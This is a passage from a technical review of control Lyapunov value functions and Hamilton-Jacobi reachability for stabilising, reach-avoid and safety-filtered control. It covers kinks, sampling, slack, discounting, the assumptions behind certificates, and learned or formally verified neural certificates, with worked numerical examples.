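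Herbert and colleagues also point out that backstepping does not guarantee a convergence rate. Near the origin it does converge exponentially, but more slowly than the CLVF requires. With z = x₂ + (3/2)x₁², the second bracket in the backstepping function, the backstepping controller gives dx₁/dt = −½x₁³ − z and dz/dt = x₁ − z. Close to the origin, x₁ and z oscillate and shrink together at a rate of 1/2. The cubic term alone would make convergence very slow, but z does not stay at zero while x₁ is nonzero. A designer who wanted a rate of 1 would have to rework the backstepping design, whereas the rate is an input to the CLVF computation.

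### Kinks, sampling and interpolation

The QP needs the CLVF's gradient, but a CLVF can have kinks, where the gradient doesn't exist. For example, suppose a turntable has to return to angle zero and can turn either way at up to one radian per second. With γ = 1 and the angle θ measured from −π to π, its CLVF is e^(|θ|−1) for |θ| above 1. The function peaks at about 8.5 half a turn from the goal, where its slope jumps from 8.5 to −8.5. Turning either way from there lowers the value at the required rate. But a program that estimates the slope at the peak from the two neighbouring grid points gets zero, so the constraint becomes 0 ≤ −8.5, which no input satisfies.

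The published proofs of feasibility do not cover this case. They rely on the claim that some input works for the slope of every smooth curve touching a peak from above. But the definition of a viscosity solution gives the opposite inequality there, and in the turntable example no input works for the slope of the flat curve. The decay guarantee still holds because the turntable can turn either way. A program can avoid the problem by using the slope from only one side of the peak.

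A kink can also make the control jump. The turntable has to turn left just to one side of the half-turn and right just to the other. An equation of motion with such a jump may have no solution in the ordinary sense, or several. Gong and Herbert therefore use *sample-and-hold* control, in which the controller measures the state, computes an input and holds it for a short time before measuring again. Each held input produces exactly one trajectory. Digital controllers also work by sampling and holding.

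A well-defined trajectory may not converge exactly. If the controller in the running example always pushes fully towards the origin and updates every 0.1 seconds, a state starting at x = 0.05 moves to about −0.05, then back again, and never settles. The QP controller avoids this here because its push weakens as the state approaches the origin, so the state shrinks by about a tenth at each update. Gong and Herbert suggest that enforcing a weaker rate might also make the control continuous. On the turntable, a weaker rate makes the jump smaller but cannot remove it, since the controller still has to turn in opposite directions on the two sides of the peak.

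The program has to interpolate between grid points. Suppose the running example has grid points at 0.8 and 0.9, where V is 1.25 and 2.5. Linear interpolation gives a value of 2.25 and a slope of 12.5 at x = 0.88. The constraint for the full rate then requires u ≤ −1.06, which is beyond the motor's limit, although the exact function would allow u = −1.

Before solving the QP, Gong and Herbert check whether any input satisfies the constraint. If none does, they first compute the smallest *slack*, an amount added to the right-hand side, that makes a solution possible. At 0.88 the slack is 0.75, so the interpolated value must fall by 1.5 per second instead of 2.25. The controller therefore always has an input, but when it needs slack, the constraint no longer guarantees the theorem's decay rate. Enforcing a decay rate of 0.5 from the start would avoid slack at this state, because the constraint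 would then allow any input from −1 to −0.97.

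## Reaching targets, avoiding obstacles and certifying the result

### What the CLVF gives on its own

A CLVF value also gives a deadline for getting close to the goal. Under a controller that meets the decrease condition, the loss after t seconds is at most V(x)e^(−γt), so it is down to a chosen level ε no later than

t = ln(V(x)/ε)/γ.

In the running example with γ = 1, V is 2.5 at x = 0.9, so the state comes within 0.1 of the origin in at most ln 25 ≈ 3.2 seconds. A full push gets it there in ln 9 ≈ 2.2 seconds. A higher rate can tighten the bound even though it raises V. From 0.9, the bound is 2.5 seconds for γ = 2 and 2.3 seconds for γ = 3. For γ = 9, it equals the full-push time of ln 9 exactly, because the weighted distance peaks just as the state passes 0.1.

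The CLVF also provides a simple safety test. V never rises under such a controller, so the system stays within the set of states whose value is no higher than that of its starting state (a sub-level set of V). If that set contains no obstacle, the system stays safe forever.

This test is often too strict. Suppose a point can move in any direction in a plane at a speed of up to 1 and must settle at the origin. A round obstacle of radius 0.5 is centred at (2, 0). The CLVF depends only on the distance from the origin, so the obstacle-free sub-level sets are discs with a radius below 1.5. A start at (−3, 0) fails the test, although the straight path from there to the origin stays well away from the obstacle.

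Outside those discs, the CLVF does not guarantee that the point avoids the obstacle, because the loss measures only distance from the goal. From (3, 0), the fastest way to lower V leads straight through the obstacle. Adding a barrier constraint to the QP controller does not always help. At (2.5, 0), where the point touches the far side of the obstacle, every input that lowers V pushes into the obstacle, so the QP has no solution. The point could move around the edge, but V would not fall at first.

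### Several targets before settling

In *Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets*, Gong, Boyang Li and Herbert plan for whole itineraries: reach one target by a deadline, reach another by a later deadline, avoid obstacles throughout, and then settle. They compute a separate value function for each target and each obstacle, and a CLVF for the final point. Each function determines which inputs are admissible at a given state:

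- For reaching, any input is admissible while the system has time to spare. Once it has none, only inputs that keep the target within reach are admissible.
- For avoiding, any input is admissible until the state comes to the edge of the region where a collision is inevitable. There, the input must keep the state from crossing.
- For settling, the input must make the CLVF fall faster than a chosen rate, which is lower than the γ used to compute it.

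The chosen settling rate may be zero, in which case V only has to decrease. In the running example, any input from −1 up to, but not including, −0.9 is then admissible at x = 0.9. A zero rate does not ensure convergence for every choice of admissible inputs, although the paper states that it still guarantees convergence. The input u = 0.8 − 2x is admissible at every state reached from x = 0.9, yet the state follows 0.8 + 0.1e^(−t) and never gets below 0.8. Choosing any positive rate prevents the state from stalling in this way.

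The program then simulates forwards from each point on a grid of starting states. At each time step, it finds the inputs that all the current tasks allow. If there are none, it discards that starting state. Otherwise, it picks one at random and holds it for the step while applying a computed worst-case disturbance. After the last target, it continues with the settling and avoiding conditions until the state enters the largest obstacle-free sub-level set of the CLVF. The simulation can stop there because the CLVF controller keeps the state in that set and brings it to rest.

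Three of the four tests used a double integrator, which is a mass with limited acceleration. The targets and obstacle in these tests were discs in the plane of position and velocity.

| Test | Starts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, one target | 401 × 401 | 39 s |
| Double integrator, two targets | 401 × 401 | 149 s |
| Double integrator, two targets, disturbance up to 0.2 | 401 × 401 | 153 s |
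| Fixed-speed car, two targets, disturbances up to 0.2 | 71 × 71 × 51 | 190 s |

In the first test, the method found almost the same set as an ordinary reach-avoid computation. The target was nearly the same as the obstacle-free sub-level set, so requiring the system to settle added little to the task.

The two-target tests show a weakness in the method. Any input is admissible while there is time to spare, so the system wanders until the deadline forces it toward the first target. From every start outside that target, it reaches the target's boundary exactly at the deadline, possibly at a point from which it can't reach the second target. Similarly, the program doesn't steer around an obstacle until the last moment, when avoiding it may take too much time. In the disturbed test, starts at (−0.96, 0.86) and (−0.49, 0.78) failed in these ways. A single unlucky random input can also make a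 start fail. The method therefore misses some states from which a controller that planned further ahead would succeed.

Hirsch and colleagues show how to build in that foresight. In their August 2026 paper, they prove that the value function of a later task can serve as the final condition of an earlier one, and that the combined value function is exact even with disturbances. If a car must be in the first target at second 5, an engineer would first compute the states from which the rest of the journey can succeed, then require the first leg to end in one of those states within the target. The theorem covers only tasks with deadlines, so the last leg would be to enter an obstacle-free sub-level set of the CLVF by a certain time. Each itinerary needs a new computation, whereas the forward method can reuse its separate functions when the order of the targets changes.

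### One disturbance or all of them

*Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets* includes a theorem that the system can complete the task from every starting state the program keeps. Without disturbances the reasoning is simple, because the simulation has found a control that works from each of these grid points. This reasoning does not cover starting states between grid points.

With disturbances, the simulation tests the starting states that the program keeps but does not prove the theorem's claim about them. The task requires success against every allowed disturbance, and the program simulates only one trajectory from each state, under one disturbance. Although each admissible set allows for the worst disturbance at the current state, a different disturbance would take the system through other states, where the tasks may have no admissible input in common. For example, a wind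 that pushes a car away from its target may also push it away from an obstacle, so success in that wind does not prove that the car would avoid the obstacle in the opposite wind.

An example from Hirsch and colleagues shows how much the worst disturbance depends on the task. A system follows dx/dt = u + d, with u between 0 and 1 and d between −1 and 1. It starts at −2 and has four seconds either to pass through the interval from −1 to 1 or to finish below 1. A constant d = −1 keeps it out of the interval but leaves it below 1 at the end. A constant d = 1 makes it finish above 1, but only after it passes through the interval. Both tasks therefore appear impossible when analyzed separately, although no disturbance can stop the system from completing at least one of them.

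### Discounting instead of amplifying

Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, compute the whole set of successful starts against all disturbances, for one target and no deadline. Let r(x) be negative inside the target and c(x) negative wherever the state is safe. Their value function is

V(x) = sup over disturbance strategies of inf over controls and times t ≥ 0 of max{ e^(−λt)·r(x(t)), max over s ≤ t of e^(−λs)·c(x(s)) }.

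The outer maximum is negative only if the system is in the target at time t and has been safe until then. A negative value therefore proves that control can steer the system safely to the target.

The exponential now shrinks with time instead of growing as it does in the CLVF. Unlike the CLVF's γ, the discount rate λ places no requirement on the system. The sign of the value at each state doesn't depend on λ, so the successful set is the same for every positive λ.

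With discounting, updating the function over a horizon T reduces the largest error in a guess by a factor of at least e^(λT). Unlike the CLVF computation, this one therefore converges from any bounded, uniformly continuous initial guess. The discounted variational inequality also has only one bounded Lipschitz solution over an infinite horizon.

According to the paper's theorem, the value is negative exactly on the successful set. The printed proof that success implies a negative value has a gap when there are disturbances. Success against each disturbance strategy makes each score negative, but the supremum of infinitely many negative numbers can be zero. The proof that a negative value implies success, which is the direction that matters for safety, is sound.

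Li and colleagues use the CLVF in a two-step method to keep the system in the target. They first find the largest sub-level set of the CLVF inside the target, then compute the states from which the system can reach that set safely. The reach-avoid controller drives the system to the set, where the CLVF controller takes over. The set must also be free of obstacles, as it is in their example. They tested the method on a fixed-speed car that drifts by up to 0.2 in each direction and must avoid three obstacles. The reach-avoid controller alone kept leaving the target and coming back, while the two-step controller settled into a ring inside it.

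In theory λ can be as large as one likes, but large values cause numerical trouble. Li and colleagues show this with the system dx/dt = u, where u lies between −1 and 1, the target is the interval from −1 to 1, and the safe region runs from −2 to 2. At x = 1.5 the exact value is about −0.22 for λ = 1 and about −7 × 10^(−25) for λ = 100. On a grid, larger positive values nearby can easily outweigh such a small number and flip its sign.

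A large λ can also stop the computation too early, because the changes between steps become so small that it appears to have converged. The controller needs the intermediate function from every step on the way to the target. From a start near 2, that takes one second, or 50 steps of 0.02 seconds. The computation stopped after 85 steps for λ = 1, but after only 28 for λ = 10 and 6 for λ = 100. For the car, raising λ from 1.5 to 10,000 cut the computing time from 76 seconds to 1.9. But the controllers worked only for λ = 1.5 and 3, and at 5 and 10 the trajectories ended before reaching the target. Li and colleagues recommend a λ between one and three times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, which limits how fast neighbouring trajectories can separate.

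### What a certificate assumes

All of these guarantees are theorems about a model. Applying them to a machine takes four further assumptions. In the running example, the CLVF for γ = 1 certifies a start at x = 0.9, but the scooter falls over if any one of them fails badly enough:

| Assumption | Example of failure | Result at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | The true dynamics are dx/dt = 1.2x + u | A full push leaves dx/dt at +0.08 |
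| Disturbances stay within their bounds | The design allows for 0.05, but a steady wind adds 0.15 | A full push leaves dx/dt at +0.05 |
| The function is accurate | The computer returns the false solution 2/(1 + x) | The controller pushes outwards |
| The controller reacts in time | The motor idles for 0.11 seconds | The state passes 1, beyond recovery |

An engineer can treat some model error as a disturbance. If the true growth rate lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the error in dx/dt is at most 0.2 for any |x| below 1. A robust CLVF that allows for a disturbance of 0.2 covers only |x| < 0.8, so it correctly leaves out the start at 0.9. Wider bounds protect against more disturbances but certify fewer states. If a gust exceeds the bounds but ends while the state still has a finite value, the guarantee starts again from that state, with a new deadline.

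The third assumption is stronger than necessary, because a function W can prove convergence without equaling the CLVF. Two conditions must hold at every state in a closed and bounded sub-level set of W: W is at least as large as the loss, and some allowed input makes W fall at rate γ under the worst disturbance. The false solution 2/(1 + x) meets both conditions, but it does not prove convergence because its sub-level sets extend to the edge of the region at x = 1, where the state escapes. Grid computations do not normally check the two conditions between grid points.

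*Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets* proves that a sufficiently short update interval exists but does not give its length. The margin shrinks towards the edge of the region, and at x = 0.99 the motor can idle for only a hundredth of a second.

The controller also requires the state as an input. Wang and colleagues list measurement noise and partial observability among the main difficulties in using certificates on real machines, along with obstacles that move or appear after the computation.

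### Learned policies and learned certificates

A certificate can make a learned controller safer without any analysis of how that controller works. For example, a neural network can supply the QP controller's reference input. In the running example with γ = 1, the constraint at x = 0.2 is u ≤ −0.4. The QP leaves a network output of −0.6 unchanged but replaces an output of 0.3 with −0.4. The guarantee depends on the CLVF and the four assumptions, not on the network's output.

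A CLVF filter makes every policy steer the system toward the goal, which is too restrictive for a robot with other tasks. Safety filters based on barrier functions or HJ reachability only keep the system out of danger. Wang and colleagues compared several of these on a simulated five-state car, using the same racing controller with each filter and running 100 trials per certificate. With a safe set computed on a grid, the car never crashed. Learned certificates kept it safe in 99 to 100 per cent of trials on average. Two hand-designed barrier functions kept it safe in 68 and 86 per cent of trials, in filters that did not enforce the input limits.

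Learned certificates are attractive because grids become impractical beyond about six state variables. But a network that approximates a value function has no guarantee of its own, even if the method that trained it does well on average. In Wang and colleagues' second benchmark, a seven-state race car, one training run produced a certificate that kept the car safe in only 94 per cent of trials, while the same method's other runs achieved 100 per cent.

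One way to check a network is to pick random starts from the states it rates as safe, simulate each one and count the failures. If about 2,300 runs produce no failure, the tester can conclude with a confidence of 1 − 10^(−10) that at most 1 per cent of those states are unsafe. Wang and colleagues simulated two seconds from each of a million starts for the race car. Such a result puts an upper bound on the share of unsafe starts over that period, but it does not certify any individual start. It also no longer holds if the machine meets a different mix of situations in use.

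A formal proof has to cover every state. One approach checks many points and uses a bound on the function's steepness to extend each check to the surrounding states. Another searches the whole state space for violations. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that verifying a fairly small network for a four-state system could take more than two hours. Retraining on the violations can also shrink the certified region, sometimes to nothing. Their method first removes violations in batches, then alternates between verification and retraining. It produced verified networks for all nine of their benchmark tasks.

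Herbert's group has also tried repairing a flawed certificate instead of rejecting it. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) start an HJ computation from a learned or hand-made safety function, even an unsafe one. Their faster variant updates only the parts of the function that need it. On ground vehicles and quadcopters, the system adapted during operation to new obstacles and to wind that the original model left out. This addresses two ways a certificate can go out of date, but the repair still depends on detecting the change and finishing the update in time.

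The approach cannot be applied directly to CLVFs. Tonkens and colleagues can compute a safety function with a rate of zero and choose any positive rate for the filter afterwards. A CLVF computed with γ = 0 may give no attraction, so the rate has to be part of the computation. The starting guess must also not exceed the true CLVF anywhere. An engineer with a bound on a learned CLVF's error could ensure this by subtracting the bound from the learned CLVF before using it as the starting guess.
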